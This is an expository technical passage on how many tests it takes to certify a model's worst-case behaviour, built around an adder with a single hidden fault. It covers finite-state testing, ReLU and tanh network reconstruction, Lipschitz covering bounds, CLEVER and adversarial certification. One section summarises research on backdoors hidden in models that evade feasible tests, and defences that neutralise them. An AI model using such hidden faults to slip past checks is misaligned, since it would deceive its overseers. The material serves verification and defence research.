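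Choosing the tests can matter even more than this. Suppose a model approves applications on the basis of 100 yes/no conditions, and should approve exactly when conditions 1, 2 and 3 all hold. Goldman and Kearns show that four tests are enough to confirm that it does if the tester knows that the model requires some fixed set of conditions. Four are also enough under the much weaker assumption that the model is monotone, meaning that meeting an extra condition never turns an approval into a refusal. One test application meets only conditions 1, 2 and 3, and the model should approve it. Each of the other three meets every condition except one of those three, and the model should refuse it. A monotone model that passes these tests is right on every other application too. If an application meets conditions 1, 2 and 3, it meets everything the approved test application meets, so the model approves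 it. If it fails one of those conditions, then one of the refused test applications meets every condition it meets, so the model refuses it.

Developers can guarantee that even a large trained network is monotonic by building it from non-negative weights and neurons whose output never falls as their input rises. The number of tests still depends on the rule the model should follow. If it should approve an application whenever at least 50 of the 100 conditions hold, the tester must try every application that meets exactly 49 or exactly 50 of them, about 2 × 10^29 in all.

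| What the tester knows about the model | Chosen tests for certainty | Random tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It returns αa + βb + γ | 3 | 1 |
| It is a polynomial in a and b of degree at most 10 | 66 | 1 |
| It is a parity of some of 100 bits | 100 | 5 |
| It is monotone in 100 conditions, and should require three of them | 4 | 1.2 × 10^30 |
| It gets at most one of a million pairs wrong | 1,000,000 | 950,000 |

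Random tests do badly on the monotone rule because a monotone model can be wrong on a single application, such as the one that meets only conditions 1, 2 and 3.

### Machines with limited memory

A finite-state machine reads its input piece by piece and keeps only a limited memory from one piece to the next. For example, schoolbook addition processes one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right, and keeps track only of whether to carry a 1, so it has two states.

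If the tester knows that the adding model works through the digits in this way, starts every sum afresh and has at most two states, then 200 sums are enough to certify it. The first hundred are the single-digit sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. In the other hundred, both numbers have two digits and end in 5, as in 75 + 65. Since 5 + 5 produces a carry, these sums test every pair of front digits with a carry coming in. The front digit of each answer shows whether the model then carried correctly. The tests cover every pair of digits in both states, so a model that passes adds all million pairs correctly, and longer numbers too.

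This is a small case of the W-method, which Tsun Chow published in 1978 for testing software. The tester brings the machine into each state, tries every next input, and then checks which state the machine moved to. If the machine might have more states than it should, the tester must also try every sequence of extra inputs that has one input for each extra state. With 100 possible pairs of digits, allowing for up to three states raises the number of test sums from 200 to 20,000, and allowing for up to four raises it to two million, which is more than the number of pairs of numbers to be added.

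A model with only four states can have an isolated fault. Two of the states handle the carry normally. A third records that the model has just read the digits 7 and 6, and the fourth records that it then read 1 and 8. If 4 and 5 come next, the model writes the wrong hundreds digit and returns 1,103 for 417 + 586. It adds every other pair correctly. If the number of states has no limit, finite testing can't identify a machine. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, a different machine would have given the same results.

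Some trained networks are finite-state machines with a known limit on the number of states. For example, a recurrent network, which reads its input in steps, might carry 1,000 16-bit numbers from one step to the next, so it has at most 2^16,000 states. With a limit that large, the W-method would require more tests than anyone could run.

### Reconstructing a shallow network

Knowing a network's design usually rules out too few functions. Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, subtracts a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. The network's output is the sum of the neurons' values, some with a minus sign. One neuron is enough to add, since a + b is never negative here. Three more can hide a fault. Let s = 1000a + b, which is different for every pair and equals 417,586 only for the pair (417, 586). Writing σ for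 the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, the expression

σ(s − 417,585) − 2σ(s − 417,586) + σ(s − 417,587)

is 1 when s is 417,586 and 0 when s is any other whole number. A network with four neurons can therefore return 1,004 for 417 + 586 and the correct sum for every other pair. The same construction works for any pair, so a tester who knows only that the model is a four-neuron network must still test all million.

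Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, nevertheless proved that an algorithm can closely approximate such networks from queries. Their algorithm queries the unknown network on chosen inputs and builds a second network with one hidden layer. When inputs follow a normal distribution, the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs is, with high probability, at most ε. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of input variables and neurons, the size of the weights and constants, and 1/ε.

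Along any straight line through input space, the output of such a network is a series of straight segments. It bends where a neuron switches on or off, and the change in slope there reveals that neuron's weights. Earlier methods looked for the bends by binary search, comparing the slope in the middle of an interval with the slopes at its ends. Chen and colleagues point out that this fails if the output is zero everywhere except for a narrow bump, because all the slopes the search compares are zero. Three neurons are enough to make a bump, and if it is a thousandth as wide as the interval, finding it takes on the order of a thousand queries. Their algorithm divides the line into short equal pieces and compares the slopes of both neighbouring and distant pieces. They prove that bends too close together to separate come from clusters of similar neurons, and that a much smaller network can approximate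 such a cluster with little average error.

The copy may therefore leave out the kind of narrow fault that matters for the worst case. Random tests can already bound the average error with no assumption about the network. The copy adds weights that the tester can inspect, but what the tester finds applies to the original only if the two networks are close on every input. Some earlier algorithms recover a network exactly, but they assume that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent and point in clearly different directions. Chen and colleagues note that this can't hold for a network with many more neurons than inputs.

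With more layers, even a copy that is accurate on average may be infeasible to compute. Chen and colleagues mention an algorithm for two hidden layers, but it too needs assumptions about the weights. For networks with a larger fixed number of layers, Berner and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that no efficient algorithm can learn them from queries if certain problems used in cryptography are as hard as cryptographers believe. The answers may contain enough information to approximate the network on average, but no feasible calculation could extract it. If the copy must be accurate on every input, the number of queries needed can also become impossibly large.

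### Checking and correcting answers with more queries

Tests alone can't confirm that a model belongs to an assumed function class, because a model that departs from the class on one untested input would still pass. But tests can show that the model agrees with a function in the class on *most* inputs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, found a way to use this agreement to get reliable answers on all inputs. Their method makes no assumption about the model, only about the correct function.

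Change the adding model slightly so that it should return only the last three digits of each sum, which makes the correct answer to 417 + 586 equal to 3. Numbers now wrap around like a car's mileage counter, with 0 following 999. The correct function f is then linear, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for any pairs x and y, where x + y adds the two pairs number by number. To compute 417 + 586, the method takes these steps:

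1. Draw a random pair, for example (123, 900), and ask the model for 123 + 900. The answer should be 23.
2. Subtract the random pair from the original one. Here 417 − 123 is 294, and 586 − 900 wraps around to 686. Ask the model for 294 + 686, which should give 980.
3. Add the two answers. 23 + 980 is 1,003, which wraps around to 3.
4. Repeat with new random pairs and take the most common result.

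Whichever sum the user wants, each query on its own is equally likely to be any of the million pairs. So if the model is wrong on 1% of pairs, each round goes wrong at most 2% of the time, and the most common result of five rounds is wrong less than once in 10,000. This bound holds for every pair, including 417 + 586, even if the model always gets that sum wrong when asked directly.

The remaining step is to check that the model is right on most pairs, which Blum and colleagues do without a judge who knows the correct answers. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains the procedure. The tester draws random pairs x and y and checks whether the model's answers to them add up to its answer to x + y. A model that always returned 0 would pass this check, so the tester also checks that raising one of the numbers by 1 raises the answer by 1. If a model passes both checks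 nearly every time, it must agree with f on most inputs.

The method is circular for addition, because combining the two answers requires an addition. It is useful when combining answers is easier than computing them, as with multiplication, where combining them takes only additions and shifts. By Warmbrand's formulas, 4,250 random checks, each using three multiplications, are enough to test Dijkstra's 27-bit multiplier in the sense of Blum and colleagues. The test fails a multiplier that gets at least one product in 16 wrong and passes one that gets at most one in 864 wrong, each with a probability of at least 95%. The 12,750 multiplications would have taken Dijkstra's machine about a second.

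To compute a particular product reliably, the method splits each factor at random into two parts that add up to it, apart from wrap-around. It queries the four products of the parts and adds them, correcting for any wrap-around. If at most one product in 16 is wrong, all four are right at least three-quarters of the time. After 166 rounds, the most common result has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

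That is a bound on the worst case, because it applies to each of the 18 quadrillion products. It covers the whole procedure but not the multiplier itself, which still has whatever faults it had before. A user who wants the guarantee has to run 664 multiplications each time. The multiplier must also treat every query separately, because if it stored earlier queries, it could answer correctly during the test and wrongly afterwards.

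The method works for any function whose value at one input can be easily computed from its values at several other inputs, each random on its own. Warmbrand's list includes modular exponentiation and the multiplication of matrices and polynomials over finite fields. The program under test could be a large trained network, since the method assumes nothing about how the program works. Nobody knows how to apply the method to questions in ordinary language, because each would have to be split into random questions whose answers combine into the answer to the original.

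### Repairing a model without finding its faults

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to backdoors, faults that an attacker hides in a model and can trigger at will. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can sometimes plant backdoors that no feasible test will detect. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a user could still remove a backdoor's effect without knowing whether the model has one.

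The first case is tasks where the correct output is close to a linear function of n numerical inputs, plus a constant. Random splitting no longer works, because real inputs usually have limits and don't wrap around. With the original adding model, for instance, subtracting 900 from 586 gives −314, which is not an allowed input. Even when the differences are allowed, they aren't uniformly random, so the attacker may have made the model wrong on those inputs.

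Their solution is to query two other inputs on a straight line through the one the user cares about, then extrapolate from the model's answers. For 417 + 586, the model's answers to 217 + 386 and 317 + 486 should be 603 and 803, and continuing the pattern gives 1,003. The actual method chooses the two inputs at random so that each by itself is uniformly distributed over all allowed inputs, which makes a rare fault unlikely to affect either. The user repeats this with other random lines and takes the median result.

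The method chooses the two inputs with probability proportional to the volume at each distance from the user's input, so it favours distant points. Suppose the allowed inputs fill an n-dimensional ball centred on the user's input. If the method instead picked a random direction and then a uniformly random point along it, half of the points would lie within half the radius, a region that holds only 1/2^n of the ball's volume. In 100 dimensions that is less than one part in 10^30, so an attacker could corrupt the whole region without noticeably affecting the model's accuracy.

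The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the user needs no new labelled examples. But extending the line magnifies small errors. The method guarantees an answer within δ of the ideal linear function only if the model is within δ/(20n) of the correct output on most inputs. When n = 1,000, that is 1/20,000 of the error the user will accept. For polynomials of degree d, the method queries d + 1 points on each line, and errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d, which is about 700 million, ignoring constants, when n = 100 and d = 3.

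Goldwasser and colleagues can also replace a whole model if its inputs are strings of bits and the correct output is close to a weighted sum of parities with no small weights. Shallow decision trees have this form. A fault on a few inputs hardly changes any parity's weight, so the user can still find which parities matter by querying the suspect model. The user then estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples, so the attacker has no influence over the new model.

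In all these cases the model must be accurate on most inputs, which the user can check with random labelled examples. The user must also know that the inputs are uniformly distributed and that the correct outputs are close to a function of the assumed kind. Goldwasser and colleagues treat the second condition as an assumption that testing may not be able to confirm, and their guarantee fails if it is false. They call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models. Their motivating example is a model that screens tax returns for fraud, and there is no known reason why the correct outputs for that problem should be close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial.

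## Smoothness, covering the input space, and reconstructing a network

Few real tasks have correct answers that follow a linear formula or a low-degree polynomial. A weaker assumption, which suits many more of them, is that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. For any inputs x and y,

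|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y).

For the adding model, let the distance between two pairs be the change in the first number plus the change in the second. Correct addition then has L = 1. If the tester knows that the model's L is at most 1, two correct answers are enough to certify all million pairs. If the model answers 0 for 0 + 0, its answer for any a + b is at most a + b, because (a, b) is a distance of a + b from (0, 0). If it also answers 1,998 for 999 + 999, its answer for a + b is at least a + b, because (a, b) is a distance of 1,998 − (a + b) from (999, 999).

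The faulty model that returns 1,004 for 417 + 586 has L = 2, because it returns 1,002 for 416 + 586, one step away. A tester who knows only that L is at most 2 must therefore try all million pairs to show that every answer is right. But 10,000 tests are enough to limit the size of the errors. If one test is placed near the middle of each ten-by-ten block of pairs, every pair is within 10 steps of a test. Over 10 steps, the model's answer can change by at most 20 and the correct sum by at most 10 in the opposite direction, so if the model passes every test, no answer is off by more than 30.

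### The covering argument

The same reasoning works for any graded error e(x) with a known Lipschitz constant L. (If the error is the distance between the model's output and the correct one, its constant is at most the sum of theirs.) For any input x and its nearest test t,

e(x) ≤ e(t) + L × (distance between x and t).

If no tested error exceeds E and every allowed input lies within r of some test, the worst-case error is at most E + Lr. The number of tests this takes is the covering number of the input space, the number of balls of radius r needed to cover it.

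Let each input consist of d numbers between 0 and 1, and let the distance between two inputs be the largest difference in any one of the numbers. The allowed inputs then fill a d-dimensional unit cube. Divide each side into k equal parts and test the centre of each of the k^d small cubes. Every input is within 1/(2k) of a test, so the error can grow by at most L/(2k) between tests. To keep this growth down to ε, the tester needs k = L/(2ε), which makes

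(L/2ε)^d tests.

For L = 2 and ε = 0.01, k is 100:

| Numbers in each input | Tests needed | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | a hundred-thousandth of a second |
| 5 | 10^10 | ten seconds |
| 10 | 10^20 | 3,200 years |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 image) | 10^1,568 | more than 10^1,551 years |

Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. No placement of the tests avoids it. A test with zero error shows that the error is at most ε only within a distance of ε/L, in a cube of volume (2ε/L)^d. Fewer than (L/2ε)^d such cubes can't cover the unit cube, so some input lies outside them all. An error function equal to L times the distance to the nearest test has Lipschitz constant L, is zero at every test, and exceeds ε at that input.

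Random tests hardly help either. With L = 2 and ε = 0.01 in ten dimensions, the cube has room for 10^20 separate bumps of height 0.01, and each test can hit only one. The earlier bound for random tests of the adding model applies with 10^20 bumps in place of the million pairs, so even a billion tests make almost no difference.

The number of tests needed depends on the dimension of the set of allowed inputs, which may be smaller than the number of values in each input. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) gives a bound for random samples of a Lipschitz function on a set where every ball of radius r has probability at least a constant times r^s. The number of samples needed for accuracy within ε everywhere on the set grows roughly as (1/ε)^s, or as (1/ε)^(s+2) if the observed values contain random noise. If a camera's images vary in only five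 independent ways, s might be 5 rather than 784, but the certificate would not cover images outside that five-dimensional set.

### Very smooth functions

A limit on L still allows sharp corners, like those on the bumps in the lower bound. Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski proved in 2009 that even if derivatives of every order are also limited, the number of samples needed may still grow exponentially with the dimension d. They considered functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose values and partial derivatives of every order stay between −1 and 1. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) reports their result that with fewer than 2^(d/2) samples (rounding d/2 down), the guaranteed error is still 1, the same as from guessing zero everywhere without taking any samples.

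To see why when d = 100, we can add the coordinates in pairs, which gives 50 sums between 0 and 2. A function that is linear in each sum when the others are fixed has 2^50 coefficients, one for the product of each subset of the sums. Requiring it to be zero at a test gives one linear equation in these coefficients, so with fewer than 2^50 tests, some non-zero function of this kind is zero at every test. We can scale it so that its largest absolute value is 1. As one sum varies from 0 to 2, the function follows a straight line and stays between −1 and 1, so its slope is at most 1 in absolute value. The slope is a function of the same kind, so the same limit holds for every higher derivative.

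One function of this kind is

(x₁ + x₂ − 1)(x₃ + x₄ − 1) … (x₉₉ + x₁₀₀ − 1).

It equals 1 when every coordinate is 0, but at a random input its size is typically around 10^−33. If this were a model's error and the judge accepted anything below 0.01, a random test would have less than one chance in 10^70 of exposing it.

Even a guaranteed estimate of a smooth function's *average* can need a number of samples exponential in the number of input dimensions, d. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues, 2013) proves this for several classes, including infinitely differentiable functions if the limits on successive derivatives are large enough. Random sampling avoids this problem for averages by offering a stated confidence instead of certainty, which is why the failure-rate bounds don't depend on d. Giving up certainty isn't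 enough to avoid it for the worst case.

### Estimating the Lipschitz constant from queries

So far the tester has known L. Queries alone can show only that L is at least a certain size. Any two queries give a slope, the change in output divided by the distance between the inputs. L is the steepest slope between *any* two inputs, so it is at least as large as the steepest slope observed, but it could be larger. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) likewise says that while some inputs remain unsampled, one can construct a lower confidence bound on L but can't estimate an upper one. If the adding model passes 10,000 tests, every observed slope is consistent with L = 1, whether or not the model returns a billion for 417 + 586. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) observes that a single pair of points can make L as large as we like while the function is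 nearly constant elsewhere.

If the slope can't change too abruptly, the steepest observed slope does approach L, but slowly. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that n random samples miss L by more than a margin set by δ. Under an assumption described there as mild, this probability is at most

3 exp(−κ n δ^(2d − 1)),

where κ is a constant that depends on the dimension d. For d = 10 and δ = 0.1, the power of δ is 10^−19, so the bound becomes useful only when n is around 10^19 divided by κ. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) also shows that estimating L from random evaluations gets harder as d grows, whatever the function. Part of the reason is that random points in high dimensions are far apart. In a 100-dimensional unit cube, two of them typically lie about 4 apart in straight-line distance, so the slope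 between them averages out anything that happens on a smaller scale.

Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced the CLEVER score, a well-known attempt to estimate L statistically, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). A classifier gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest score. Let g be the winning label's lead over a rival. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance near an input x, no change to x smaller than g(x)/L can put the rival ahead. This L is the largest size of g's gradient near x, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. CLEVER samples gradients at random points around x and uses extreme value theory to extrapolate from the largest ones. It fits a distribution from the Weibull family, which has a finite upper limit, and takes that limit as the estimate of L. Computing the gradients normally requires more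 than black-box access.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample in which each input value is rounded to one of 255 levels before it enters an ordinary network. The network works almost as before, but its output now changes only in jumps. Between jumps its gradient is zero, so CLEVER rates it as extremely robust. A function with jumps has no finite L, which CLEVER requires, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps for a single input value take up a billionth of its range, there is a 99.999% chance that 10,000 sampled gradients will all be zero.

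He added that similar failures can happen by accident because computers round small gradients to zero, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the method uses scores from before the final layer, where this rounding is less of a problem, and samples so many points that some will probably fall outside a small region of misleading gradients. That answers the concern about accidents, but the probability of sampling a point outside the region still depends on the region's size.

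A tester who compared outputs at well-separated inputs would detect the staircase, because the output changes from one step to the next. Both methods would miss a narrow bump between the tests. A usable upper limit on L has to come from another source, such as the network's weights, or from averaging the model's answers over random noise added to the input.

### How many samples it takes to reconstruct a ReLU network

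Knowing limits on the network's size and weights gives an upper limit on L. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender ask how much this helps in reconstructing the whole network from samples. They consider networks with d inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU neurons, and h layers of at most 3d neurons each. In the simplest version, every weight and constant lies between −c and c. The learner knows all this and must produce a function that differs from the network by at most ε on every input.

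Berner and colleagues prove that any method that succeeds for every network in this class needs at least

m ≥ (c^h × (3d)^(h−1) / (1536 d ε))^d

samples. In their example, d is 15, c is 2, there are seven layers and ε is 1/1024. This network has only about 11,000 weights and constants, but the formula gives about 10^160 samples, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

The proof uses bump functions and has four steps:

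1. Build a bump from ReLU neurons. For each coordinate, two neurons produce a profile that is zero at first, climbs to 1 at a chosen value, then falls and keeps falling below zero. Add the d profiles, subtract d − 1 and replace negative results with zero. Since no profile exceeds 1, the result is positive only where all d of them are positive, which is inside one small cube. The remaining layers make the bump taller.
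2. Hide it from the samples. If the bumps are narrow enough, the unit cube has room for more than m of them side by side, so at least one contains no sample. The learner sees only zeros and must return the same function for that bump, for the same bump upside down and for the zero network. For at least one of the two bumps, that function is wrong by the bump's full height.
3. Place the bump at random on a grid with enough positions that any set of samples misses at least half of them. Any fixed method now has a large error on average over the positions.
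4. Extend this to methods that make random choices, by the same reasoning as for the circuits (Yao's principle).

As with the circuits, adaptive sampling doesn't help. Observing the network's gradient at each sample wouldn't help either, because the gradient is also zero everywhere outside the bump.

Depth and width enter the formula because each layer can multiply slopes by up to c times its width. In the example, the limit on the weights allows L to be as large as about four trillion, so a bump can be extremely narrow and still exceed 1/1024 in height. The upper bound on the number of samples uses the same fact. Berner and colleagues derive a limit on L from the limits on the weights and then apply the covering argument, which shows that

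(d × c^h × (3d)^(h−1) / ε)^d

samples are always enough. For the example this is about 10^243. The two bounds grow in the same way with accuracy, depth and the size of the weights, but they differ by a factor that depends on d. Berner and colleagues conjecture that neither is quite optimal.

Tighter limits on the weights can greatly reduce the lower bound. If the squares of the weights in each layer add up to at most 4, instead of each weight being at most 2, the bound for the same example falls to about 7 × 10^15 samples. Under this tighter limit, the bound is below one sample for any ε above roughly 0.011, so it excludes no number of samples. The number of samples still grows exponentially with d, but only when the required accuracy is very fine.

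A small average error is much easier to achieve, because a narrow bump occupies very little of the cube's volume. Berner and colleagues cite standard results showing that the number of samples needed for a small average squared error grows only polynomially with d.

### What happened in experiments

A bump that exists somewhere in a class of networks may never appear in practice, so Berner and colleagues also tested ordinary training. They drew 40 "teacher" networks with random weights and trained "student" networks to imitate them from 100 to 100,000 samples. The networks took one or three input variables. Across 8,640 runs, they varied the students' width, the number of samples per training step and the random starting point. They then compared student and teacher on about 16.8 million random inputs. The largest difference they found is a lower bound on the true worst case.

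The largest errors were clearly greater than the average ones, and with one input they seemed to stop shrinking as the number of samples grew. In the hardest case with 100 samples and one input, even the best student's largest error was 0.0027, about eleven times its average error of 0.00024. This error came from a spike in the teacher that fell between two samples, much like the bump in the proof, although nobody had designed these teachers to contain spikes.

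In another experiment, Berner and colleagues trained a 22-layer network to reproduce a known wavy function of one variable from 1,000 random samples. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest was 0.19, about 68 times as much. The spikes here were in the trained model, not in the function it was learning, which never changes faster than about 34 per unit. Copying the value of the nearest of 1,000 evenly spaced samples would therefore have kept the error below 0.02 everywhere. Random samples leave wider gaps, but the comparison shows that a network can fit its samples well and still change more sharply between them than the target function ever does.

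These experiments used at most three inputs, so they don't show how common such spikes are in large networks. Berner and colleagues say their theorem is also a worst-case result and leave open whether such bad cases are typical.

### From reconstruction to certification

A tester usually knows the correct function and only has to check that the model matches it. Checking took far fewer tests than reconstruction for the rectangles of "yes" answers, but it doesn't for these networks. If the correct network is zero everywhere, each test rules out at most one of the bumps of height ε that fit side by side, as with the million single-pair faults. Certifying that the error is below ε everywhere therefore takes at least as many tests as there are such bumps. In the example with 15 inputs and seven layers, the construction gives about 10^187 bumps for ε = 1/1024. This is more than the 10^160 in the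 reconstruction bound because the general proof gives up some precision to cover randomised methods.

The bound also holds for correct functions other than the zero function, provided a network in the class could add a bump to them, as a network with some spare neurons usually can. Conversely, a tester who could reconstruct every network in the class to within ε would need no further queries, because they could compare the reconstruction directly with the correct function. So 10^243 tests would certify any network in this example to within ε.

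### Other kinds of network

Berner and colleagues' theorem covers only ReLU networks, and they left other architectures to later work. In *The sampling complexity of learning invertible residual neural networks*, Li, Grohs and Petersen (2024) studied networks in which each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. They required each correction to have a Lipschitz constant below 1, so that every block can be run backwards. This is a severe restriction, and they narrowed the problem further by assuming that the learner already knows everything except one small final block.

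The guaranteed error still shrinks no faster than m^(−1/d), because that block can shift one coordinate slightly within a small cube and leave everything else unchanged. The limit on slopes keeps the bumps low. With 15 inputs, this construction can't produce a bump higher than about 0.011 inside the unit cube, but it can fit about 4 × 10^15 bumps of height 0.001.

Li and colleagues also considered convolutional blocks, where shifting the input values along by one place shifts the output in the same way. A bump in one position then has copies in the shifted positions, so a single sample can rule out up to d positions at once. This reduces the number of samples needed by at most a factor of d, so the number still grows exponentially. They list finding a practical architecture that avoids this growth as an open problem. Their result holds around every known function whose slopes are neither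 too steep nor too shallow, so the hard cases aren't confined to the neighborhood of a few odd functions, but it doesn't give the probability that training would produce a hard case.

Even when small networks can approximate a function very well, guaranteeing a small worst-case error can take a very large number of samples. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) considers functions that some network with n weights can match everywhere to within n^(−α). A large α means that accuracy improves quickly as the network grows. However large α is, the guaranteed worst-case error from N samples falls no faster than about N^(−1/d), as Grohs and Voigtlaender had already shown. In ten dimensions, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 10^10 times as many samples. The paper also extends the analysis to neural operators, networks whose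 input is itself a function, such as the temperature at every point of a room. For neural operators, the worst-case error doesn't fall as any fixed power of N.

Networks built from tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, look more promising at first. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) proves that almost any 2P + 1 sample points are enough to control such a network's size everywhere, where P grows with the size of the network. This is possible because tanh never becomes exactly flat, so a tanh network can't be exactly zero outside a small region. But it can come very close. With s = 1000a + b, as in the four-neuron example, the expression

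½ tanh(40(s − 417,585.5)) − ½ tanh(40(s − 417,586.5))

is almost exactly 1 for the pair 417 + 586 and less than 10^−17 for every other pair. Adding it to a correct adder produces the familiar fault and leaves every other sum correct to 17 decimal places. A tester who could read answers to unlimited precision would notice the difference on other pairs. For anyone else, the error at 417 + 586 could be more than 10^17 times the largest error at the tested pairs. The same paper warns that small errors may still take a large number of samples.

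For transformers, some results deal with long inputs. *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling* (2026) compares two transformers of a kind whose output on a long input can be approximated from a random sample of its tokens. The largest difference between them on inputs of any length is at most

(the largest difference on inputs of up to n tokens) + c/√n,

for some constant c. If c were 1, checking inputs of up to 10,000 tokens would settle all longer ones to within 0.01. The assumption does much of the work here, since it excludes a model whose answer to a million-token input turns on one particular token. The tester also still has to bound the largest difference on the shorter inputs, which brings back the covering problem. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) determines how many random examples it takes to learn a transformer, but its bounds concern the error rate under a distribution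 and not the worst case.

### Perfect scores with unstable answers

Bumps are faults far from any test, but a network can also be wrong immediately next to inputs it gets right. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) shows this for classifiers that answer 0 or 1. For a large family of data distributions, there is a network that makes no mistakes on either the training data or the validation data (the examples held back for checking it), yet an arbitrarily small change to the input can flip its answer on nearly half of those examples. With 10,000 examples, there is a probability of at least 99.97% that at least 4,800 are unstable in this way.

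In the construction, the network gives one answer inside an n-dimensional cube and the other outside it, and the unstable examples are exactly at the cube's corners. A small random nudge keeps such an example inside only if it moves the example inwards along all n coordinates, which happens with probability 1/2^n. For n = 20, almost every nudge flips the answer.

Another network with the same architecture also gets every example right and is stable around all of them. The two agree on all the data, so any score computed from those data is the same for both. Their weights can even be almost identical.

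A small Lipschitz constant doesn't rule out unstable answers. The network computes a score and answers according to which side of a threshold the score falls on. Bastounis and colleagues show that the score can be made to change as slowly as we like without altering any answer, because the unstable examples lie exactly on the threshold. The covering argument limits how far the score can move between tests, so it guarantees the final answer only where the score is further from the threshold than this limit.

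This instability is much easier to find than a hidden bump, since a tester could change each example slightly and query the network again. But Bastounis and colleagues also construct distributions on which a network is very likely to be stable around every example tested and still be unstable on a future one. For n = 20, the chance that any given example is unstable can be about one in two million. There is then about a 99.5% chance that all 10,000 examples are stable, in which case even a perfect check of the inputs around them would miss the unstable example.

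## Certifying the neighbourhood of each tested input

Covering the whole input space takes too many tests unless the space has only a few dimensions. A tester may therefore settle for showing that the model's answer stays the same at every input within some distance r of each tested input. Most work on this is about classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list, such as the kind of object in an image. A change too small for people to notice can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer.

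### Adversarial loss

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, count an input x with correct answer y as a failure if the classifier h gives any other answer somewhere in the neighbourhood of x. The adversarial loss is the share of inputs that fail in this sense:

adversarial loss = the probability that h(z) ≠ y for some z within r of x, when x comes from D.

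An input can fail because h misclassifies it, which takes one query to check, or because h's prediction changes nearby, which may take many queries to detect. The definition treats y as the correct label throughout the neighbourhood, so if the correct label changes within the neighbourhood, even a perfect classifier has a positive adversarial loss.

The correct answer changes from pair to pair, so for the adding model we can instead count a pair as a failure if the model gets it or any of its neighbours wrong. Let the neighbours be the pairs reached by changing each number by at most 1. The model that fails only on 417 + 586 then has an adversarial loss of nine in a million. A tester who checks 10,000 random pairs and all their neighbours makes about 90,000 queries and has an 8.6% chance of finding the fault. Testing 90,000 single random pairs gives the same chance, so checking neighbourhoods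 doesn't make an isolated fault easier to find for a given number of queries.

With continuous inputs, each neighbourhood contains infinitely many points, so the tester can't check them one by one.

### When a few queries settle a neighbourhood

Ashtiani and colleagues call a function class certifiable for a given kind of neighbourhood if some tester can estimate the adversarial loss of every classifier in the class to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The test budget may depend on ε and δ but not on the classifier or the distribution of inputs.

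In the main example, each input is a point in the plane, and the classifier answers "yes" on one side of a straight line and "no" on the other. The neighbourhood of x is a diamond, the set of points whose horizontal and vertical distances from x add up to at most 1. Five queries are enough for each x, one at the centre and one at each corner. If all five answers agree, the centre and corners are on the same side of the line, and so is the rest of the diamond. A sample of 18,445 random inputs is enough to estimate the adversarial loss to within one percentage point, as it is for a failure rate. At five queries per input, that makes 92,225 queries.

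If the neighbourhood is a disc instead of a diamond, the same class is not certifiable. A disc has no corners, so a line can cut off an arbitrarily thin sliver. The tester can narrow down where the line runs, but after any finite number of answers, some lines consistent with those answers just cut the disc and others just miss it. If all inputs are at the disc's centre, the adversarial loss is 1 when the line cuts the disc and 0 when it misses. Ashtiani and colleagues prove this only for deterministic testers and leave randomised ones to later work.

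They avoid the difficulty with a tolerant version of certification, which uses two nested neighbourhoods. The estimate must lie between the adversarial loss for the smaller neighbourhood minus ε and the loss for the larger one plus ε. If the neighbourhoods are discs of radii 1 and 1 + γ, the tester can fit a regular polygon between them and query its corners. The number of corners grows as 1/√γ, so 23 are enough for γ = 0.01 and 223 for γ = 0.0001.

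A fixed list of queries must include every corner of the neighbourhood, because for each corner some flat boundary cuts off that corner and no other. The number of corners depends heavily on the neighbourhood's shape. In d dimensions the diamond has 2d corners, which is 1,568 for a 28 × 28 image. If every pixel may change by up to a set amount, the neighbourhood is a cube with 2^784 corners, or about 10^236.

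Even tolerant certification fails for some very simple classes. Ashtiani and colleagues give the example of classifiers that output "yes" at a single point of the plane and "no" everywhere else. Such a classifier is the continuous version of the model with one wrong pair. The two-model argument applies again, because the "yes" could be at an untested point inside the smaller disc or outside the larger one.

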